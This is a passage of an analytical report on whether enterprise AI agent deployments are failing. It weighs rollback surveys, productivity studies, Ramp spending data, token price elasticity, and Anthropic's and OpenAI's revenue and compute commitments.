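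Sinch benefits commercially if companies blame failed agents on their messaging software. The cover of its brochure, *The AI Production Paradox*, tells customers: "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure." Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Firm Data on AI* that paid online surveys aimed at executives can attract many impostors, up to 80% of respondents by one estimate, and Sinch does not publish how its panel verified people's jobs. The survey is still decent evidence that rollbacks are common among large companies, but it cannot show that most customer-facing agents fail. In the same survey, 98% of the companies said they were increasing their investment (Sinch, 2026).

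Companies cancelled many software projects before AI, too. The Standish Group, a research firm, reported in 1994 that companies cancelled about 31% of their software projects and finished only about 16% on time and on budget. In its more recent surveys, roughly a fifth fail outright and about half run late, cost too much or lack planned features. Researchers have criticized these definitions because a good program can count as troubled if someone underestimated its cost. Gartner's forecast would put cancellations of agent projects at about twice the recent rate for ordinary software and somewhat above the 1994 rate. S&P Global's 46% is harder to compare because it includes proofs of concept, which companies run partly to drop bad ideas before spending much on them. Agent projects probably do fail more often than ordinary software projects, but by a smaller margin than the headlines suggest.

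### Evidence that agents stay in use

G2, a website where businesses review software, surveyed more than 1,300 business buyers in 2025 and found nearly the opposite of what Sinch found. VentureBeat reports that 57% had agents in production, 83% were satisfied with them, and fewer than 2% of agents failed once deployed. Tim Sanders, G2's head of research, criticized the MIT study for counting a project as a failure if the company had not announced an effect on profit. His criticism is only partly fair, because the study also relied on interviews with users and executives. G2 has its own commercial interest, since it sells marketing services to software companies.

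The 2% and the 74% can both be roughly right, because many companies that rolled back an agent will have fixed it and put it back to work, which G2 would not count as a failure. Among G2's respondents, 39% reported a security incident since they began using AI. About a third of the companies let agents act first and undid bad actions afterwards. For such a company, undoing a mistaken refund is routine, but a stricter company might take the whole agent offline over it.

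Estimates of how many companies use AI at all vary more than tenfold, according to Yotzov and colleagues. They worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% used AI. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American businesses did in December 2025. Neither survey separates agents from simpler uses such as drafting text. Payment data avoid some of the problems with surveys. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that 43.5% of the American businesses in its data paid Anthropic for subscriptions or tokens in July 2026, but those businesses are Ramp's customers and may be quicker to buy new software than other firms.

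Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025. Only a quarter had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production, though another 54% expected to do so within three to six months. Other companies already had agents in regular use. *Measuring Agents in Production* drew on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 builders, but its main results cover only the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Of these, 80% said they wanted higher productivity. Among those who had compared agents with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agents. The study therefore shows how agents that reached a pilot or production work, but not how many failed before then.

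### Whether companies produce more

Buyers who are satisfied with AI tools may be wrong about how much the tools help them. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source programmers (METR 2026). The programmers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, so a survey of them would have suggested that the tools helped.

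The slowdown finding no longer applies to current tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment understates the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI made work 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where programmers had expected a substantial benefit. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that newer models appeared to speed programmers up materially. Programmers' refusal to give up the tools is good evidence that the tools are useful to them, but not that their employers earn more.

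Earlier experiments with simpler tools found larger gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes two of them. In the first, programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished an exercise 55.8% faster. The second, a trial with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff. Senior programmers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that GitHub's own researchers ran the first experiment, with only 95 programmers and a single two-hour exercise.

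Faster coding does not necessarily make a company much faster. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code, and a tool makes that part 25% faster, they save about 6% of their working time. That saving can disappear if others then have more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies this problem at a software company with several hundred engineers that aimed to double its output and did not limit token use. *Vibe Coding* reports that by 2024 programmers generally believed they worked faster while their organizations delivered software more slowly and less reliably. Better models may not solve this. The November 2026 study *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* reports in its title that models with better test scores did not increase output. If that holds widely, companies will have less reason to pay for the best model.

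Results in online retail are easier to interpret because a shop can count its sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of users on a large cross-border shopping site. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much AI added to what the site already did. The four applications that raised sales were together worth about $5 per consumer a year. The site used generative AI within its existing processes, so the results show that AI can earn money for a retailer, but not that an agent working on its own would.

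Studies of whole firms have reached different results. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raises labor productivity at European firms by 4% without cutting jobs. Medium and large firms get most of the gain, and spending on software, data and training increases it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee at large American companies. Deep adoption was rare among them, at 5.7% in 2025, up from 1% in 2022, and technology companies accounted for two-thirds of it.

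The most negative result comes from *The Innovation Tax* (2026), which covers 809 US financial institutions and estimates that adopting generative AI lowered an average bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of shareholders' money) by 4.28 percentage points. The paper interprets this as the early cost of a technology that pays off later. But American banks typically earn a little over 10% on equity, so a drop this large seems too big to come from AI tools alone. The banks that adopted AI were already strong performers, and other changes there may account for part of the drop.

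In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A gain of a few percent is also hard to notice when prices, demand and staffing are changing. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, much less than the coding trials would suggest for programmers. The evidence for 2025 is more consistent with useful tools that have small and uneven effects on company results than with widespread collapse. Most of these studies measure AI in general, so they may miss improvements in agents since then.

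### Ramp's Sunday test

Employees mostly work from Monday to Friday, but agents can work every day, so Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for agents working without people by measuring how much AI businesses use on Sundays. If businesses spread their token use evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be one-seventh, or 14.3%. At Ramp's customers, it fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for card payments, which people mostly make at work. Kharazian and a colleague at Ramp, Ryan Stevens, concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

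The test shows that businesses are not using agents heavily on weekends, but it does not measure whether agents succeed. An employee who starts an agent on Tuesday morning and checks its work at lunch may be getting excellent value.

Comparing weekday and weekend token use can also miss agents that work alone. One reader of the article pointed out that work arrives on weekdays. A furniture shop's agent could settle every complaint without human help and still use most of its tokens on weekdays, when customers write. Another reader cited AT&T, which reportedly has nearly 500 agent workflows in production and gives each one more autonomy only after its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. A company that does this could add supervised agents faster than it frees existing ones from supervision. ZenML reports that automated triggers now start more sessions of Ramp's own internal coding agent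 than people do. Some of these triggers run on a schedule, but others respond to events in other systems, and those events may well follow the working week.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose that use started by people has the same Sunday share as card payments, and that autonomous use is spread evenly across the week, with 14.3% on Sundays. A Sunday share of 9.8% would then mean that about 42% of token use was autonomous in late 2025, and 6.3% would mean that none was by the summer of 2026. Autonomous use is unlikely to have vanished in a year when models improved. More likely, the 2025 figure reflected something else, such as enthusiasts coding at weekends, and ordinary office workers later diluted their share.

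Sunday use grew even as its share fell if total use grew by more than 56%, and according to Goldman Sachs, total token use across the industry grew many times over in the same period. The data also come from businesses that pay through Ramp, so tokens that a software company buys to run its customers' agents would appear under the software company, if at all. The test would be more convincing if it recorded who started each session and whether anyone checked the result.

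### Which deployments fail, and why

Agents with broad jobs and many steps have the most trouble. Challapally and colleagues found that companies succeeded quickly with narrow work such as sorting expenses and reviewing contracts, but that an attempt to hand over a company's whole purchasing process failed. Agents that companies keep using tend to have limited freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of the agents studied run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 16 of the 20 teams interviewed had set out the sequence of work in advance. Builders most often named reliability, along with related technical problems, as their top priority. Among G2's respondents, those whose programs kept a person involved were twice as likely as those with fully autonomous programs to report cutting costs by 75% or more.

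How quickly people can check an agent's work also matters. A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes, but a mistake in an insurance claim prepared by an agent may not come to light until the insurer refuses to pay. Even in coding, builders of software agents in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) complained about unreliable evaluations, poor measures of productivity and knowledge that experienced employees had never written down. They also found that updating the underlying model could break a working agent, so a more capable model can cause a failure.

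Data exposure is mostly a risk for agents that deal with customers. About 31% of Sinch's respondents said they had pulled an agent because it leaked personal or customer data, about a fifth because it made things up or put the brand at risk, and about a sixth because they could not establish what it had done. Many companies therefore start with agents for their own employees, who can catch errors before they do much harm. The furniture shop's complaints agent has a harder job than an agent that summarizes complaints for the staff, even if both use the same model.

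Poor integration causes failures that have little to do with the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams that had to limit what their agents could do because of old systems and the security rules around them. Half of the marketing leaders in Gartner's October survey said their organizations lacked the technology and data that agents need. Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst quoted in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, says most organizations have not built the organized, central data that agents need. Working with outside suppliers may reduce the problem. In the MIT sample, tools that companies developed with suppliers reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built alone. But the companies that chose suppliers may have been better organized to begin with, as the study acknowledges.

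Cost matters most when use is heavy and the benefit is hard to trace. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude, Anthropic's model, with more value for customers. By contrast, for the teams interviewed in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the price of running an agent was negligible beside the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Those interviews date from 2025, before token use at many companies had grown to the level that alarmed Uber. More recently, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that AI spending per employee fell 9.7% in August 2026 among the heaviest-spending 1% of firms, though summer holidays may explain part of the fall.

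A company that cancels an agent because of cost may try again when prices fall, and one that lacks usable data may try again once it has organized its data. Neither needs a more capable model to do so. An agent that loses track of its task after twenty steps may need a more capable model, but one that leaks customer records may need only tighter permissions. Since 2025, outright cancellation of working agents seems less common than either temporary rollback or continued use without a measurable return.

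## Whether failed deployments reduce the laboratories' revenue

Companies often roll back agents but seem to cancel working ones less often, so any effect on the laboratories should appear first as slower growth rather than falling sales. Growth slowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, and OpenAI's annualized revenue has barely moved since September. But token prices fell steeply over the same months, so flat revenue could mean either that customers are giving up on AI or that they are using more of it at lower prices.

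### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the next three months, using an amended prospectus. The research firm Sacra gives quarterly figures in its company profile, *Anthropic*.

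| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them it would have added about $6.0 billion, so lower prices explain roughly two-fifths of the shortfall against the second quarter. This assumes customers would have used just as much at the old prices. If lower prices encouraged them to use more, Anthropic lost less than $600 million.

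Most of the slowdown came after July. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), written for software founders, notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. It infers growth of only 3% to 4% a month in August and September. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, which would mean growth had picked up again.

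OpenAI's growth stopped more abruptly. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, but insiders say customers have since stopped raising their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the blame falls on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, which several early testers disliked. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, which is compatible with flat revenue in October and November.

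These figures come from unnamed sources, and annualized revenue is an informal measure. According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of customer usage based on recent usage. A sudden change in usage therefore changes the figure quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross counting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net counting). If the provider kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI $80, though both would have $80 after the provider's cut.

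In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. That figure used Anthropic's gross method of counting revenue, because investors wanted a direct comparison. By OpenAI's own method, annualized revenue in September was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. The apparent $20 billion drop in October therefore came from a difference in accounting, not a loss of customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so by the gross method the two companies were roughly level in September.

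Contracts would protect little of Anthropic's revenue if customers became disappointed with agents. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and the rest from subscriptions. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned, which is less than one quarter's sales. If many large customers had been abandoning agents, the effect would probably have appeared in Anthropic's revenue within weeks.

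Anthropic's existing customers are spending more overall, even if some of their agents have failed. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now pay about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as paying nothing.

### Who pays

The payments company Ramp has the most detailed public data on business spending, drawn from transactions by more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp publishes monthly figures on AI spending per employee for the median firm and for the heaviest-spending 10% and 1%.

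The sample has two weaknesses. Many of Ramp's customers are startups and other early adopters, and SaaStr points out that such companies led the rush to use as many tokens as possible in the spring. The top 1% is also a small group, so a few firms or late transactions can change its figure. Ramp first put July spending in this group at about $7,400 per employee, revised it to $7,976 a month later, and had raised it to $9,873 by the September update. The total increase was about a third, far more than the 9.7% drop in August that first alarmed people who follow the data.

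The later figures suggest that the pause among the heaviest spenders was short. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that their spending fell 13% in August, recovered most of that in September and reached about $10,200 in October. The top 10% spent $801 per employee in October, about the same as in September, and the median firm spent $16.32.

Ramp customers' total AI spending barely grew in August and September, then rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. At that pace it would grow about 22% in a year. That is fast for most industries but much slower than the growth of Anthropic's revenue, which had just risen 47% in a quarter.

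According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-funded firms in technology, finance and technical services. If every other company stopped paying, the two laboratories would lose 20% of their business revenue, the same as if the top 1% cut its spending by a quarter. A 40-employee furniture shop that spends at the median rate pays about $650 a month for all its AI. SaaStr calculates that a 100-employee firm among the heaviest spenders spends as much as about 600 median firms of the same size.

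This explains how many companies can have trouble with agents while revenue keeps rising. The surveys that found frequent rollbacks counted each company once, however much it spent. A failed agent costs the laboratories very little revenue at a typical company but could cost them a lot at a large software startup. Ramp's data may exaggerate the contrast, because they include relatively few of the big, older corporations that spend little per employee but employ many people.

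Anthropic's own accounts also show a small fraction of customers providing much of its revenue. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, but only 21% in the third quarter. 许 cites a different measure from the data firm YipitData, which shows the share of Anthropic's top 1% of customers rising from 25% to 46% in the year to August.

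Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives the highest estimate of total business spending, $177 billion, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe demand is strong. It attributes 69% of the total, about $122 billion, to the frontier laboratories. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to about $118 billion, including everything consumers pay for ChatGPT. Google's revenue and gross counting could explain some of the difference, but Menlo's figure still looks high. The upward trend is easier to accept, because the laboratories' own revenue also grew several times over.

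### Separating price from volume

Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in October while spending rose 1.65%. Ramp's customers must therefore have used about 29% more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29).

For changes this large, it is best to calculate the price elasticity of demand with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(1.287) ÷ ln(0.79) ≈ −1.07

A negative price elasticity means that use rises as the price falls. At −1, revenue stays flat, and cheaper tokens raise revenue only when the elasticity is more negative than that, such as −2. October's figure was close to −1, so the laboratories processed many more tokens for nearly the same revenue.

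One month of data is not enough to tell how customers respond to price. New models came out, more companies signed up and some customers may have given up, and any of these could also have changed use. The table shows how the October figures would look under three assumptions about what would have happened if prices had stayed the same.

| Change in use without any price cut | Extra use caused by the price cut | Elasticity | Effect of the price cut on revenue |
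|---|---|---|---|
| 10% increase | 17% | −0.67 | 8% lower |
| None | 29% | −1.07 | 2% higher |
| 10% decrease | 43% | −1.52 | 13% higher |

Ramp's October figures are consistent with both the top and last rows of the table. In the top row, customers are enthusiastic about agents, but price cuts are costing the laboratories money. In the last row, customers are abandoning agents, but the low price of tokens makes this harder to see.

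The measurements have other problems. Kharazian's price and spending figures may not cover exactly the same weeks. The average price also falls when a customer switches from an expensive model to a cheap one, even if no laboratory changes its prices. And laboratories may be cutting prices partly because demand is weak.

Each laboratory decides how its software splits text into tokens, so the amount of text in a token can change. Suppose a new version produced 30% more tokens from the same text, and the laboratory lowered its price per token to keep bills the same. The data would show 30% more tokens at a 23% lower price, even if nobody used AI more than before. Ramp recorded similar changes in October. Nothing suggests that a new way of splitting text caused them, but the example shows that token counts can rise without any increase in use.

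Estimates from other periods are much further from −1. Tunguz's figures from Ramp's data, in which token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, give an elasticity of about −2.8 by the same method. Morningstar reports that at Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites, token volume rose 59% in July and spending rose 37%, which implies a price drop of about 14% and an elasticity of about −3. Both periods included fast growth that had little to do with price, so neither estimate isolates the effect of price. Compared with October's figures, though, they suggest that lower prices came with much less extra spending in the autumn than before.

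### The Jevons argument and the price cuts

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Optimists expect cheaper tokens to increase total use in the same way, an effect known as Jevons's paradox. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, talks about "two exponentials". The first is the growth in compute that models need as they become more complex, and the second is the growth in the number of people and agents using them. Lower prices raise the laboratories' revenue only if demand is more elastic than −1, meaning that a 1% price cut increases use by more than 1%.

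In *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, Cordle calls the paradox "a management narrative, not a law". He cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use will grow 24-fold by 2030. If that growth took four years, prices could fall by about 55% a year without reducing revenue. Ramp's average price fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, a rate of about 65% a year. If token use grew 24-fold in four years while prices kept falling at that rate, revenue from tokens would shrink.

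But use has grown much faster than forecast. At October's pace, use on Ramp would grow about 20-fold in a year. That pace is unlikely to last, but prices are also unlikely to keep falling as fast as they have been. Cordle is right that nothing guarantees higher revenue, but the evidence so far does not show that revenue must fall.

By June, OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Asianet Newsable. In July, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone could download and run the model. 许 reports that OpenAI cut its prices within three days of that release. On July 30, it cut the price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and that of the mid-priced Terra by 20%, according to The Stack. OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency gains. Anthropic dropped a 50% increase for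 Sonnet 5 planned for September, which would have raised the price from $2 to $3 per million tokens read and from $10 to $15 per million written.

Open models probably explain only part of this, since OpenAI was considering price cuts a month earlier because of Anthropic. Few businesses have switched to open models. Ramp finds that only 3.6% of its customers use them, and the true share is probably lower because Ramp counts payments to routing services that also sell closed models. Menlo estimates that open models account for 19% of businesses' AI use but only 4% of their AI spending. Open models can still push prices down without winning many customers, because a buyer only needs to be able to threaten to switch.

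Anthropic's prices stayed higher than OpenAI's but also fell. Between August 1 and early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Another index, from Ornn, which 许 cites, shows Anthropic's price falling from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. The two sources give different price levels, probably because they weight customers and models differently, but both show a large drop.

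### Why spending stalled

Companies disappointed with their agents may have stopped increasing their spending. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reports a warning that mainstream American companies are pulling back. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta closed internal leaderboards ranking employees by token use, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

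But companies were using more AI, which suggests that disappointment was not the main cause. The share of Ramp's customers who pay for AI rose one percentage point in October, to 56.8%, a slightly bigger gain than in September. The growth in customer service spending is even harder to reconcile with widespread failure. Customer service departments accounted for 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June, and for 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks they may be using the models for customer service chatbots, which work much like the furniture shop's complaints agent. Companies in the rollback survey had particular trouble with customer-facing agents, yet spending in this area grew faster than almost anywhere else. The data are new, and a few large customers could account for much of the rise, but they do not suggest that companies are pulling back.

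Lower prices fit the evidence better. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to the falling price of top models, according to SaaStr. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, so a customer could be satisfied with it and still spend up to 40% less on the same tasks. Many companies have also made a cheaper model the default for their employees. In Ramp's data, the most capable models' share of tokens fell from about 53% in early August to 45% a month later. Their share of spending then rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, so companies have not simply kept moving to cheaper models.

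Summer holidays probably had a smaller effect. SaaStr estimates that Anthropic needed about $1.4 billion more in the third quarter, or 8% of its revenue, to match its second-quarter increase. Spending dips by about 20% for two weeks over Christmas, which lowers a quarter's spending by about 3%. A summer dip of the same size would have cost Anthropic about $0.5 billion. Together with the $600 million from price reductions, it would explain roughly three-quarters of the $1.4 billion gap.

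It is also possible that engineering departments already have most of the coding agents they want for now. Engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from a peak in the summer. Kharazian says the department's spending "stutters along, despite rising usage". If total spending had been the same in June and October, the growth in customer service spending would mean all other departments together spent about an eighth less. Menlo estimates that the laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and no product can keep up that rate for long.

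Huang thinks spending on tokens has much more room to grow. He has said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Spending by the top 1% is about $122,000 a year per employee, including employees who are not engineers. But Huang sells the chips that process the tokens. Usage also keeps rising while spending does not, which suggests that price matters more than a shortage of tasks.

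New customers are unlikely to make up for slow growth among existing ones. 许 quotes Kharazian as saying that the market seems to be at the top of its S-curve, where nearly everyone who will buy a product already has it, so growth has to come from deeper use. Customer service departments could provide some of that growth, but Kharazian expects them to choose cheap, fast models over the most capable ones, which earn the laboratories their highest margins.

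Disappointing returns can also make customers more sensitive to price. A company that can measure what an agent earns may pay a high price for the best model, but one that cannot see a return has little reason to and may run the agent on a cheaper model. The laboratory would then lose revenue even though nobody cancelled the agent. This is probably the main way commercial failure reduces revenue today, but Ramp's data cannot distinguish it from ordinary cost-cutting. Some customers leave for reasons unrelated to returns or price. Spellbook, which reviews contracts with AI, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra.

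Some causes of OpenAI's plateau are probably specific to the company. Forlini mentions strong competition from Anthropic for business customers and a new Google model that is taking market share. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic does not necessarily change the two companies' combined revenue. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic's, so neither was growing quickly at the other's expense. The share of Ramp's customers who pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% that month, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on prices.

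### Money that comes from investors

The laboratories' revenue is more fragile than its growth suggests because their heaviest spenders depend on investors. Startups backed by venture capital spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity firms, according to Ramp figures that 许 reports. Some use agents heavily in their own work, while others sell products built on the laboratories' models and have to buy more tokens as they grow.

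In November 2025, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in a round led by the investment firms Accel and Coatue, with Nvidia and Google among the other investors. Three months later, Coatue and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, and Nvidia took part again. Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic, so Coatue's money helps fund Anthropic's revenue, which supports the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic.

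This is less suspicious than it sounds because Cursor has paying customers, so its spending on tokens is circular only when it uses investors' money. Even if Anysphere had spent the whole $2.3 billion on Claude, it would have come to about 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In every industry, investors also fund startups that buy from other companies the same investors own.

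The larger problem is that many startups depend on the same investors. Suppose a startup charges the furniture shop $100 a month for its complaints agent and pays a laboratory $150 for the tokens, with investors covering the loss. If the agent fails and the shop cancels, the laboratory loses $150 a month in revenue, more than the shop was paying. If the agent works well but the investors lose interest in AI, the startup has to raise its price or close, and the laboratory may lose the same $150.

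In the hypothetical laboratory's accounts, customers cut their spending before investors became nervous. With customers like these, who may be paying with investors' money, both can happen at once. A fall in technology shares might make it harder for a laboratory to raise money in the same month that its best customers start saving on tokens, even if their agents were working as well as they had hoped. Ramp can see that a startup paid Anthropic, but not whether the money came from the startup's customers or its investors, so nobody outside these companies can say how much of the laboratories' revenue is exposed in this way.

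## Whether laboratory revenue determines spending on computing power

Anthropic's prospectus contains unusually detailed accounts for a frontier laboratory. Out of revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research compute for future models, Kahn reports. It had also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in later years. As of June, its customers had promised to buy only about $10.8 billion from Anthropic.

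Laboratories have to commit to buying compute long before they know how much revenue it will bring in. Amodei described the problem at a conference in December 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). A laboratory that buys too little capacity loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it sees about a 90% chance of exceeding. But when a company's sales have just grown 14-fold in a year, even a cautious forecast can include a lot of growth.

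Anthropic's compute spending this year therefore depends mostly on what it expected when it signed the contracts, and much less on this year's sales. Sales also influence how much compute the company is willing to contract for next, and determine how long it can keep paying for what it has already signed.

### Halving Anthropic's revenue

If half of Anthropic's revenue had disappeared in the first half of 2026 while it kept buying the same compute, it would have taken in $8.1 billion and spent $12.1 billion on serving and research, leaving a gap of about $4 billion for the half-year before other costs. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which would have covered a gap of that size every half-year for about 16 years.

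Kahn's research figure of $9.7 billion is probably too high for compute alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts the company's total compute and infrastructure expenses for the half-year at $8.945 billion, which is less than that. The $9.7 billion most likely covers the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. With the lower figure, the gap shrinks to about $0.8 billion.

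A harsher version of the test keeps every cost, including salaries and sales. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so the company's costs were about $17 billion. With half the revenue, it would have been $8.8 billion short. At that rate, $131 billion would still last more than seven years. The much larger net loss in the same accounts, $80.7 billion, has little to do with the company's ability to pay. Mowshowitz explains that it came from a rise in Anthropic's share value, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

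Losing customers would still hurt Anthropic's research budget more than the hypothetical laboratory's, because Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers, while that laboratory spent 40%. If a furniture shop cancels $650 a month of AI, Anthropic saves roughly $95 and loses $555 that it could have spent on research or other costs. The loss is smaller if the $2.4 billion omits some serving costs, such as the cost of serving people who use Claude for free.

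Anthropic's compute spending did not slow when its revenue growth did. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Spending rose almost 80%, from about $5.5 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue grew 47%. This is good evidence that the company does not match its compute spending to its sales from one quarter to the next.

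About half of the third-quarter bill, $5 billion, went on compute that Anthropic bought at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. The company plans to replace this compute with cheaper capacity in data centers that others will run for it. TechCrunch, whose analysis Dina cites, considers the drop in margins more likely to be temporary than lasting.

The short-term compute is also what Anthropic could drop first. Its non-compute costs in the third quarter were about $4.5 billion, excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If revenue had halved to $8.5 billion and the company had dropped all its short-term compute, it would have spent $4.9 billion on the remaining compute and ended up less than $1 billion short. But it would have had roughly half as much computing power, and research would have lost a great deal because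 Anthropic spends much more on it than on serving. With $131 billion in reserve, managers could choose to make that cut but would not be forced to.

### When the commitments fall due

The result changes once the contracts for later years fall due. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. This is well above the totals Kahn gave in October because it covers all of the company's purchase and lease contracts, including those signed after September. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this amount in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

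The $70.7 billion alone is 1.8 times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate, and slightly more than its annual revenue at that quarter's rate. The cloud companies are the largest group of creditors. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity.

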